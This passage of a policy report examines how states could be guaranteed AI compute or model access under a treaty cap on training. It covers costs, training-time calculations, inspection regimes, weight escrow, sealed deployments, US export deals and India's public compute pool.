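But these measurements come from a world without a cap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, several times the limit in the MIRI draft. If that limit applied to everyone except licensed developers, nobody else could lawfully train another open model of this size. Tighter controls on distillation would close off another way to catch up. The lag would grow with every model the licensed developers released, and a state that had refused an access guarantee because open models were close behind could end up years behind. The risk is smaller under an equal cap, since the leaders would have to stop as well.

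### Subsidies and prices set by national income

A guaranteed quota is of little use to a state that cannot pay for it. Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere. That is $240 a year, at least 20% of average annual income per person in low-income countries. They suggest varying prices with local incomes, perhaps by charging customers in rich countries more to cover the difference. Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business charge different prices in different countries, but no leading AI developer did so at the time.

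The comparison with Netflix is weaker than it looks because, as Leicht explains, a discounted token uses the same chip time as a full-price one. In a shortage, the developer gives up a full-price sale to provide it. Another viewer in Malawi, by contrast, costs Netflix almost nothing, so even a low price adds to profit. Dennis and colleagues add that some developers were reportedly losing money already, which makes deep voluntary discounts unlikely. Customers in rich countries could also disguise their location to get the lower price. A guarantee with verified accounts and a fixed quota would make that harder, though the supplier would still have to watch for resale.

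The other option is for governments to pay. Dennis and colleagues point to Gavi, through which donors subsidise vaccines for poorer countries, and to the Export-Import Bank of the United States, which finances foreign purchases of American technology. The bank authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023, less than a sixth of one year's frontier bill in the example above. If 50 countries each received the quota in that example at a tenth of the list price, governments would have to cover about $2.4 billion a year. Donors could reduce this sum by reserving frontier models for the work that needs them and using cheaper models for the rest. A donor government might insist that the money go to its own country's developers, as export banks usually do, which would give the recipient less freedom to change supplier.

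## How guaranteed compute would work

Under a compute guarantee, a state could own chips and keep them at home, reserve chips in a foreign company's data centre, or receive hours on a machine that several countries share. Under a cap, all three arrangements would involve inspectors, who would check different things in each.

### Chips at home, chips abroad and shared hours

Suppose Kenya receives 1,000 H100s and installs them near Nairobi. Under the MIRI draft, Kenya would own the chips but would have to list their type, number and location in a register and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving a chip, Kenya would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so Kenya could not strip it for parts.

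Inspectors would also watch the chips at work. Scher and colleagues suggest tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power, heat and network traffic, and staff on site. The operator might have to declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some jobs to check the declarations. If inspectors still could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The technical body could also restrict how the chips connect. Training spreads one calculation over many chips that constantly exchange results, while inference needs much less traffic between them. With slow cables, the chips could still be used to run models but not to train a large one. If a guarantee specified the number of chips but not the speed of their connections, the recipient could end up with inference only.

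Some proposed checks would also examine the content of the work. One measure in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would use software to scan every prompt and answer for signs of banned research. A ministry that ran a model on its own chips might still have to let a foreign inspector's software read its prompts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that works from outside the chips by recording fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster. The fingerprints would give inspectors evidence of how the operator used the chips, but the treaty would still have to define which uses are legal.

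With reserved capacity, the chips might be in Ireland while Kenyan engineers connect remotely and choose what code to run. The cloud company would maintain the chips, and inspectors would visit the Irish site. Under the MIRI draft, each state must report large training runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, so a Kenyan university's run on Irish chips might fall under both governments' jurisdiction. A guarantee should specify which government applies for approval and whether Ireland may refuse a run that the treaty allows. The cloud company could provide another check if it had to report how much compute its customers use for training, a requirement that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

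On a shared machine, the state would receive a quota of chip-hours, each equal to one chip working for one hour. Scheduling software would start a job when enough chips were free, so a user might have to wait. Inspectors would need to follow each model from one session to the next, because a developer can stop a run, save the weights and continue weeks later. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement can set its threshold in total FLOP or in FLOP per second. Inspectors can estimate FLOP per second from the chips in use, but they need a complete record to check total FLOP.

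### How long a training run takes

A state can work out what its chips could train with one formula:

Training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP per second is the fastest rate at which a chip can calculate. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives 989 trillion, or about 10^15. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so in practice they achieve only a share of that rate, called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and sixteen perform 6.4 × 10^15. At that rate, 10^22 operations take about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days.

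| Training run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (MIRI draft requires approval above this) | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP (its limit for further training of a finished model) | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (its limit for a new model) | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 20 years | 116 days | 28 hours |
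| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 2,500 years | 40 years | 145 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Their estimate is shorter because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which let an H100 do twice as many operations a second. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Their draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so using 8-bit numbers would let a developer finish sooner but not perform more operations in total.

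Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a state with 1,000 chips could complete the largest legal run in a month. With 10,000 chips it could finish in three days, but the run could be no larger. It could use the extra chips for experiments, more models or inference. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the largest legal run would take 79 years on 1,000 chips and about nine and a half months on 100,000. Negotiators therefore need to know the cap before they can judge an offer of chips.

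Developing a model also takes compute beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If a national laboratory used twice as much compute on experiments as on its final run, a project with a 29-day final run would take 87 days.

### What the same chips could answer

Many large models use only some of their weights, called active parameters, for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

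If inference achieves 20% utilisation, the 1,000 chips perform 2 × 10^17 useful operations a second, enough for a million tokens. That comes to 86 billion tokens a day, or about 1,700 for each person in a country of 50 million. The total includes both the model's input and its answers. If four-fifths of the tokens are input, each person gets around 350 tokens of answers a day, or roughly 260 English words.

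Utilisation is usually lower for inference because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch weights from memory again for each token. Processing the question keeps the chips busy calculating, since the model can process the whole question at once. Operators raise utilisation by serving many users together, so that each fetch helps to answer several questions.

Long inputs add a lot of work that the simple count leaves out. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's newest chips worldwide could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The estimate was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. It fell to 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000 tokens of input, as when an AI agent works through a large body of code.

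Professional users also need far more than 1,700 tokens a day. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or over 23 million per employee per day. At that rate, the country's 1,000 chips would serve only about 3,700 people. The chips could serve more people if the software saved and reused its work on repeated text, and fewer if most inputs were long. Because 1,000 chips could either give the whole population a few short answers a day or support a few thousand heavy users, the government would have to ration computing power.

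A guarantee written in H100-equivalents could also mislead a state that mainly wants inference, because the unit measures only calculation speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, so a single copy needs at least seven H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for calculation grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips. A guarantee meant for inference should specify both, or a supplier could meet it with chips that calculate quickly but run large models badly.

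### Dividing chips between training and serving

Chips that are training a model cannot answer questions at the same time. With 1,000 H100s, the choice looks like this:

| Chips used for training | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Tokens per person per day during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1,700 |
| 250 | 116 days | 1,300 |
| 500 | 58 days | 860 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 0 |

One full training run takes chip time that could otherwise process about 2.5 trillion tokens for the country's users, or 8% of the chips' yearly capacity. That may be acceptable for a model that the country will use for several years. But hospitals and schools that depended on the service could not go a month without it, so the government would probably reserve a fixed part of the cluster for training. A laboratory that wanted to run experiments all year would need that part permanently.

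People use AI models less at night, and a cloud company would normally give the idle chips other work. A cap could make this difficult. If inspectors had fitted slow cables to keep the chips on inference, the operator could not switch to training every evening. If the cables were fast, inspectors would have to check each change of use. A state that wants both uses might do better with two separate promises, such as chips at home for inference and a quota of hours on a shared machine for training. The largest legal training run takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which the state needs only when it has a model ready to train.

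### New models against old ones

A state that trained a model up to the MIRI limit would still use less compute than went into some models that are already free. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Both exceed the limit on new training. The state's 1,000 chips could match either run in four to five months, so the state would reach the treaty's limit well before it ran short of chips.

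The limit also forces a choice between a larger model and one trained on more text. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as inference, because it also requires calculating how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach 10^24 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. A model with 10 billion could be trained on ten times as much text. It would also need only a tenth of the computation per token to answer questions, so the same chips could produce about ten times as many tokens. A government that had to serve 50 million people on 1,000 chips would have good reason to choose the smaller model.

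The leading closed models are much further ahead. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 150 times the MIRI limit. The first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 used more than 10^27 FLOP, over a thousand times what the draft would allow for a new model.

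These ratios do not directly measure differences in ability. Better training methods, if the approved list included them, would help a newcomer catch up with DeepSeek-R1 but would do much less to close a thousandfold gap. For general work, the recipient would usually get more from its chips by running an existing open-weight model than by training a new one under the limit. The argument for training a new model then depends on the tasks that existing models do badly, such as working in a local language.

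### What a thousand chips would cost

Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its launch in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so 1,000 of them would cost $34 million at that price. This leaves out servers, networks and buildings, which add a substantial cost, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Including these costs, Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world, cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that rate, Kenya's cluster would cost $50 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip than Amazon does.

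Electricity adds much less. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 would need 1.6 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power would cost $1.4 million a year. Some states, however, would struggle to supply that power reliably.

Replacing chips costs more than powering them. Epoch AI found that developers stop using a leading chip for frontier training a median of 3.9 years after its release. If Kenya spread its $50 million over four years, it would pay $12.5 million a year, or about $14 million with electricity, plus staff and repairs. Chips can keep running after four years, so a country that only wanted inference might keep them longer.

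Renting costs a little more than owning. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, charges $2.00 an hour for an H100, or $17.5 million a year for 1,000. This seems to be close to what large customers pay. In an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the Dwarkesh Podcast put the price of renting a gigawatt of AI compute at $10 billion to $13 billion a year, which is $1.80 to $2.30 an hour at New Carlisle's ratio of power to chips. Owning and renting are close enough in cost that a state could reasonably choose between them based on control, and a donor could fund either.

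At $2.00 per chip-hour, the chip time for the largest run the MIRI draft allows would cost $1.4 million, not counting experiments. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million. Under a low cap, many governments could therefore afford the largest legal training run, although they would still need the staff and data.

Whether a compute guarantee saves money on inference depends on which model it replaces. If the rented chips were busy all year, a million tokens from the 100-billion-parameter model would cost about $0.56. That is about three times the $0.18 list price calculated earlier for GPT-6 Luna. It is about 4% of the $14.40 for Claude Fable 5.2, but that model is far more capable than anything the state could train under the limit. If demand filled only half the capacity, the cost per token would double. A state that only wanted cheap inference could therefore do better with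 an API, and would need other reasons to choose guaranteed compute.

Even a generous guarantee would be small compared with the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spent enough to rent 1,000 H100s for a year about every four hours. By late 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, each much more powerful than an H100. If states divided those chips by population, a country of 50 million would receive about 21,000.

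The wording of the guarantee would matter more as the chips aged. The performance a buyer gets per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years, so after five years the same budget buys roughly four times as much. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A promise of 1,000 H100s would therefore lose value quickly, while a fixed share of the supplier's capacity would hold its value better, though the supplier would have to keep adding chips.

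Under the MIRI draft, chips might become outdated more slowly, because the treaty bans research into faster designs. But replacing worn-out chips could become harder. The United States and China could limit how many chips the world produces each year, leaving room for replacements and modest growth. Both countries would also have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even to another member, so a recipient could not count on making its own chips. To last, a compute guarantee would need to reserve part of each year's chip production for the recipient.

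## Arrangements between an API and raw compute

Several arrangements fall between API access and raw compute, and suppliers already sell some of them. A developer can run a copy of its model inside the recipient state. A third party can hold the weights in case supply stops. A state can also train its own model with a cloud company's tools, or on chips that inspectors monitor. The table lists these arrangements roughly from least to most control for the recipient.

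| Arrangement | What the recipient can change | What it can inspect | Who can stop it | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API use | Its own instructions and software | Answers only | Developer, cloud company, supplier state | The recipient's data; answers that a rival could use for distillation |
| Fine-tuning through the API | Also the model's behaviour on chosen tasks, within the developer's rules | Answers and test scores | The same three | Also the training examples |
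| Dedicated copy run by the developer in the recipient's territory | How to divide the reserved capacity among users | Answers, the building, network traffic | Developer, supplier state, recipient | Weights, if a thief gets into the site |
| Sealed weights on the recipient's machines | Users, network, perhaps the date of updates | Answers and traffic, but not weights | Developer, when the licence expires; recipient | Weights, if the seal fails |
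| Weights in escrow | Nothing before release, everything after | A test of the deposit; after release, the weights | Escrow holder and any state with power over it | Weights, from the holder or after release |
| Open weights on guaranteed chips | Weights, filters and instructions | Weights, but rarely the training data | Whoever controls the chips; treaty inspectors | Altered versions without safeguards |
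| Managed cloud tools for training | Data and design, within the tools' limits | Its own results, but not the company's software | Cloud company and its government | Data and the new model, to the cloud company |
| Supervised training on allocated chips | Anything in the approved plan | Its whole project | Inspectors and the chips' owner | Code and data, to inspectors; the new weights |
| Unrestricted chips | Everything | Everything | Nobody at once; suppliers of replacements later | Dangerous models that no outsider has seen |

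The order is rough because control over a finished model differs from control over training. A state with an open-weight model on its own chips can change that model however it likes. A state that trains through a cloud company's tools can make a new model, but the company can switch the tools off.

A supplier can also give different users different rights within one arrangement. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, describes "structured access", in which rules determine who may run a model, who may fine-tune it and who may build it into other products. For example, the rules might let every Kenyan hospital query a model but allow only one national laboratory to fine-tune it.

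### Frontier models inside the recipient's borders

Fine-tuning through an API gives users slightly more control than ordinary API use. Kenya's health ministry might upload a few thousand fever reports with good summaries. The developer would train the model on them and give the ministry access to the altered version, but not its weights. If the developer retired the underlying model, it would normally retire the altered version too, and the ministry would have to repeat the process on the successor.

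With a dedicated copy, the developer runs the model on machines that serve only the recipient, in a data centre on the recipient's soil. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* lists three risks for a country that imports AI: the supplier may raise prices, cut back supply to use the chips elsewhere, or stop supply altogether. A dedicated copy mainly protects against cutbacks, which are harder to make quietly when the machines are reserved. It protects much less against a complete stop, since the developer's staff can still shut the model down from abroad. The recipient's police could seize the building, but they couldn't use the model's weights if the developer had encrypted them.

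OpenAI's country partnerships are the best-known attempt at local hosting. OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, offered to help build data centres in partner countries and to provide each with a suitable version of ChatGPT. Partners would also invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. For Stargate UAE, announced later that month, the Emirati company G42 agreed to build the site in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle agreed to operate it. The host therefore gets a large data centre, while OpenAI keeps the weights and decides when to update the model. The US government decides whether the chips may be sent there.

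Leicht thinks most of these deals are too limited to supply a whole national economy. He thinks the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which has stalled, came closest to a broad arrangement. He also warns that a data-centre deal can tie the infrastructure to a single model provider, and suggests negotiating some freedom to switch.

A developer can go further by shipping encrypted weights to the recipient's data centre and letting the recipient run the machines. The chips there have a security feature called confidential computing, which decrypts the weights only inside protected memory. A chip gets the decryption key only after it produces a signed report proving which program it is running. The recipient owns the hardware, but its engineers can't copy the model unless they defeat the protection.

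Suppliers sell versions of this today. Google announced in August 2025 that customers could run its Gemini models on hardware in their own buildings, with no internet connection. Microsoft's Azure Local platform runs the company's cloud software on a customer's premises. Microsoft's *Advancing sovereign AI with Foundry Local and Azure Local* (2026) pitches it to governments and operators of critical infrastructure with sensitive data or poor connections. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026), Microsoft now sells its local AI software and confidential virtual machines for the platform. It is also previewing a way to switch a connected site to disconnected operation. A state could presumably stay connected in normal times and disconnect if it feared a cutoff, though it would then have only the models it had already installed.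 The platform's value to a recipient state depends on which developers license their best models for it.

The most important term for sealed weights may be how long the licence lasts. If the key expires every 90 days, a recipient whose supplier refuses to renew it has at most 90 days to find a substitute. A three-year licence would protect the recipient much better, but it would make it harder for the developer to stop misuse before the licence expires.

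In June 2026, Anthropic shut down all access to two models because it could not reliably comply with an American restriction on foreign nationals, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports. Anthropic would probably also have shut down any dedicated copy it operated in Nairobi. But a sealed, disconnected copy with time left on its licence could have kept running, although using it might have broken American law.

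Sealing also limits what the recipient can do with the model. Kenya could test the model by asking it questions, but could not examine the weights for hidden loyalties or remove a filter that blocked its own scientists.

### Weights in escrow

Escrow keeps the weights from the recipient unless the supplier breaks its promise. Software buyers have long used a similar arrangement, in which the seller deposits its source code with a third party that releases it to the buyer if the seller goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. Nobody appears to have tried this with a frontier model for a foreign government, so a treaty would have to work out the terms.

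Suppose Anthropic deposits the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 in escrow for Kenya. If the holder is a bank in New York, an American order that stops the API could also stop the release. If the holder is a Kenyan ministry, Kenya could take the weights whenever it liked. A Swiss holder would suit both sides better, but someone would still have to get the weights to Nairobi during a dispute.

A safer design would place an encrypted copy in Kenya at the start and split the key among five institutions in different countries. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that any three holders can rebuild it and any two learn nothing. Kenya would want to be sure that the United States could not pressure three of the five into refusing, while the United States would want to be sure that Kenya could not persuade three to release the key early.

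The supplier state would also have to allow the export. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of the strongest closed models. The government never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds it. A later administration could write a similar rule, so depositing the weights in Kenya on the day of signing would be worth more than a promise to deliver them later.

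Negotiators would probably argue longest about which events should release the weights. Bankruptcy and a total shutdown are easy to recognise, but a supplier could also apply pressure by halving the quota and blaming a chip shortage. Leicht points out that exporters can always feign constraints that no contract covers. The trigger would therefore need to be a number both sides can measure. For example, the holders might release the key if the supplier delivered less than 80% of the promised tokens for 14 days in a row.

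The arrangement would need an exception for recipients that had broken the treaty. Otherwise, a state could start a banned training run, lose its access as a penalty and receive the weights. Someone must judge whether the exception applies. If they decide before the release, hospitals may wait months for a model, but if they decide afterwards, a wrongful release is permanent because nobody can recall weights that a government has copied.

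A firm trigger would also discourage cutoffs, because the supplier would lose control of the model by stopping service. But the developer would bear most of that loss, even if its government had ordered the shutdown. The developer would probably demand compensation from that government, or offer to deposit only an older model.

Leicht argues that a country can't stockpile AI capability. Escrow only partly gets around this, because it stores the model but not the computing power to run it. At the rates worked out for Kenya's 1,000 H100s, supplying 10 billion tokens a day would take about 120 of them for a model with 100 billion active parameters and about 600 for one with 500 billion. Kenya could run open-weight models on these chips in normal times and switch to the escrowed model in an emergency. But if it rented the chips from an American cloud company, a single order could cut off both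 the API and the fallback.

The deposit would also have to include the software that runs the model. A developer that serves its model on Google's chips, for instance, would need a different version of that software for Nvidia's. Only a rehearsal, perhaps once a year, would show convincingly that everything works. The holders would unlock the model inside a sealed machine, and engineers would check its answers.

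How quickly the deposit goes out of date depends on the cap. Suppose there is no cap and open models stay eight to ten months behind. If the developer made one deposit a year, on the day of the model's release, and the cutoff came at a random time, the deposit would be six months old on average. Open models would match it two to four months later, so Kenya would have gone to great trouble for a short advantage. If the developer deposited every new model on release, the advantage would last the full eight to ten months.

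Escrow would be far more useful under an unequal cap, because no new open models would match the deposited one and Kenya might rely on it for years. If an equal cap stopped larger training runs for everyone, even the licensed developers would improve on the deposited model slowly. Miotti's 2023 treaty would rule out escrow for the strongest models, since it bans possessing them.

### Open weights on guaranteed chips

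Recipients can download an open-weight model's weights from the first day, whereas escrow releases them only after a breach. ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that DeepSeek released V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April 2026 with open weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them. A ministry that had downloaded V4-Flash could have kept using it after DeepSeek retired it.

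A recipient that has a model's weights may still not know where the model's behaviour came from. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, note that DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the training data. Users found that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square. A recipient could try to train away such a refusal, but it could not search the training data for other political choices it hadn't noticed. Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publish everything, but Smith and colleagues observe that such projects get less attention and use than large companies' models.

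American agencies already have an arrangement that a recipient state might want to copy. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that the two companies offer Nvidia's open Nemotron models on machines cut off from unsecured networks. The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. If a foreign government got the same terms, its suppliers could withhold new versions, support and replacement chips, but they could not take back the model.

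The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to keep publishing good models. Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has proposed a middle course. SmarterX describes it as a staged path from a monitored API to full release, with each step depending on evidence that it is safe. A guarantee could cover a model at every stage, so the recipient would begin with API access and receive the weights if the tests went well. The guarantee could not set the release date in advance, because that would defeat the purpose of the tests.

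Most states will probably combine arrangements. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects countries to seek assured access to foreign models while building domestic capacity, including modified versions of foreign open models, in case that access fails. Leicht recommends a similar mix, with the most sensitive government work done in secure domestic data centres. He suggests that European allies might jointly keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a fallback, but warns against forcing firms to use it in normal times, since they would then have worse tools than their foreign rivals.

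### Training with a supplier's tools or under supervision

A state that wants to train a model can rent from either of two kinds of cloud company that Dennis and colleagues distinguish: those that give users direct remote access to hardware and those that provide ready-made tools. Direct access suits experts who want to try new designs, while the tools suit a team that would struggle to divide a model among hundreds of chips or restart training after a chip fails.

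With managed tools, the contract should specify who keeps the finished weights and whether the recipient may download them. If it may not, Kenya could spend months training a model and then only be able to run it on one company's machines, at that company's price. Dennis and colleagues see a donor's ability to adjust or withdraw help as needs change as an advantage of cloud computing, but a recipient would see it as a reason to download its model early.

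Under supervision, a developer needs the consent of inspectors as well as the supplier. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how this could work. Before a large training run, the developer would submit a case that the run is acceptably safe, including the model's expected capabilities and plans for security and testing. During the run, auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the data centre was being used. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip failed to answer in time, it might be running unreported training, and the auditors would learn this without seeing the content of the work.

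After the training run, regulators could test the model and decide whether to allow its release. A state might therefore pay to train a model lawfully and still lack permission to use it, so a compute guarantee would need to specify who decides on release and on what grounds.

Unrestricted chips would come with none of these conditions, but the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit would keep such clusters tiny.

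### What American export deals promise

The United States has a programme for exporting complete AI systems. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the International Trade Administration asked groups of companies to offer packages with five layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The programme received 78 applications, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages in November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). American diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu".

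The benefits go to the sellers, who get diplomatic support, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal finance, although the International Trade Administration says that selection guarantees neither a licence nor financing. A buyer gets whatever its contract provides, and some packages are closer to an API than the phrase "complete system" suggests. Salesforce's package, for example, runs on the company's cloud software on American infrastructure.

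The rules also limit which models a buyer can get. A package may include a foreign open-weight model if a qualifying American-owned company deploys, fine-tunes and supports it. It may not include a model from a "country of concern" such as China, which excludes DeepSeek and Kimi. In exceptional cases, a foreign developer can supply the models for a package in its own country if the Secretary of Commerce decides that this serves American interests. A government could therefore ask for its national developer to be included.

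Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the programme should serve as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. The second phase, which opened on 30 November, may move further from their advice, since companies can now seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers. This could be an improvement for a buyer, which might get help to buy chips alone and run a model of its choice on them.

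Qatar's deal is closer to a compute guarantee. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Even if each chip only matched an H100, QAI's share could complete the largest training run allowed under the MIRI draft in about seven hours.

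However, the deal sets a maximum and does not oblige any manufacturer to deliver chips. Qatar must also accept rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and American officials will continuously monitor compliance. If both parts of the deal reach their limits, American companies will run two-thirds of the chips, so most of the capacity in Qatar would amount to local hosting.

Other countries face stronger pressure in the same direction. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach forbidden buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company that meets them can therefore install chips in São Paulo without this licence,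 while a supplier would need one to sell the same chips to a Brazilian university. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, so a state that buys chips freely today may later need American permission to replace them.

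## Whether states can use the compute they are given

Chips are useful only if somebody powers them, maintains them and gives them work. Development economists call a country's ability to use aid productively its absorptive capacity. For AI, this means the ability to turn an allocation of chip time or model access into work that somebody needs. In early 2026, users were running only about a fifth of the chips in India's large public pool, even though Indian companies said they could not get enough.

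### What a working cluster needs

The 1.6 megawatts that 1,000 H100s need is a small load for most national grids, but the cluster needs it around the clock. If the grid fails for six hours a day and the site has no backup, the cluster loses a quarter of its output, and each failure also destroys any training work since the last saved copy. Fuel for diesel generators to cover those six hours would cost about $950,000 a year, assuming they burn 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour and diesel costs $1 a litre. That is almost as much as the grid electricity for the other eighteen hours. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, so the site also needs cooling that works in the local climate.

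A state can have enough power stations and still be unable to get the power to a data centre. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a report on India's data-centre boom, found that India wasted 11% of its solar generation in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid could not carry it.

Network links are probably a smaller obstacle. Training a 100-billion-parameter model up to the MIRI limit would take 1.7 trillion tokens, which fill about 7 terabytes. A one-gigabit line can carry that in 15 hours. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance said on a panel that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds made it impractical for India and Indonesia to share compute (Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026). Such a delay would matter for a single training run split between the two countries, but hardly for a job that runs entirely in one of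 them or for a written answer that takes several seconds.

The cluster also needs operators who can find failed chips at any hour and researchers who know what to run. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Omprakash Subbarao, who heads an R&D arm of the Indian Institute of Science, says that building compute is easier than running it reliably, and points to past downtime at AIRAWAT, India's AI supercomputer. He also sees a shortage of researchers who can design models and prepare data, and thinks even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a lack of text in Indian languages. Collecting language data is slow. An Indian campaign that asked volunteers to record their speech had gathered fewer than 80,000 usable samples, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the same institute.

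Somebody must then pay about $14 million a year to keep a cluster of 1,000 H100s running, including chip replacement. Some institution must also use the results. A model that predicts crop disease is of little use if the agriculture ministry has nobody to send to the farms. At the panel with Seow, Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest group Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that are underused for lack of local data, suitable models or skills.

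Any one resource may be worth little without the others because these factors multiply. If the power is on 75% of the time, users fill 40% of those hours and half of their jobs produce something useful, 1,000 chips produce only as much as 150 fully used ones. Doubling the number of chips would raise that to 300. Getting users to fill 80% of the hours would have the same effect and could be much cheaper.

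### India's public pool

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion. The programme mostly subsidises the use of chips rather than buying them. Private cloud companies own the chips and bid to supply them, and the government pays part of an approved user's bill, according to veda.ng, a personal site that compares official claims with parliamentary records. The pool had reached 38,231 chips by March 2026, according to IANS (2026), an Indian news agency.

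The Indian government advertises an average price of ₹65 (about $0.75) per chip-hour, but that average includes chips poorly suited to training large models. The lowest bid for an H100 was ₹153. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) gives the subsidised price as ₹92 (about $1.06), which is that bid minus the maximum subsidy of 40%. This is still only about half of GMI Cloud's price of $2.00.

Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, startups and small firms ran 76, and researchers ran 27. By August there were 237 approved projects with a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That total appears to leave out the largest grants, because the developer Sarvam AI alone reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours. The government covered $11 million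 of Sarvam's bill of about $28 million.

By August, the government had chosen 20 proposals for support under the programme, and the developers had released several models, including Sarvam's with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI. Under the MIRI draft, Sarvam could have used its allocation to complete the largest legal training run in about a week. A low cap would therefore reduce the need for large blocks of training time, and more of a pool like India's would have to go to inference.

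Published counts of how much of the pool people use differ widely:

| Source | Chips offered | Chips allocated or used | Share |
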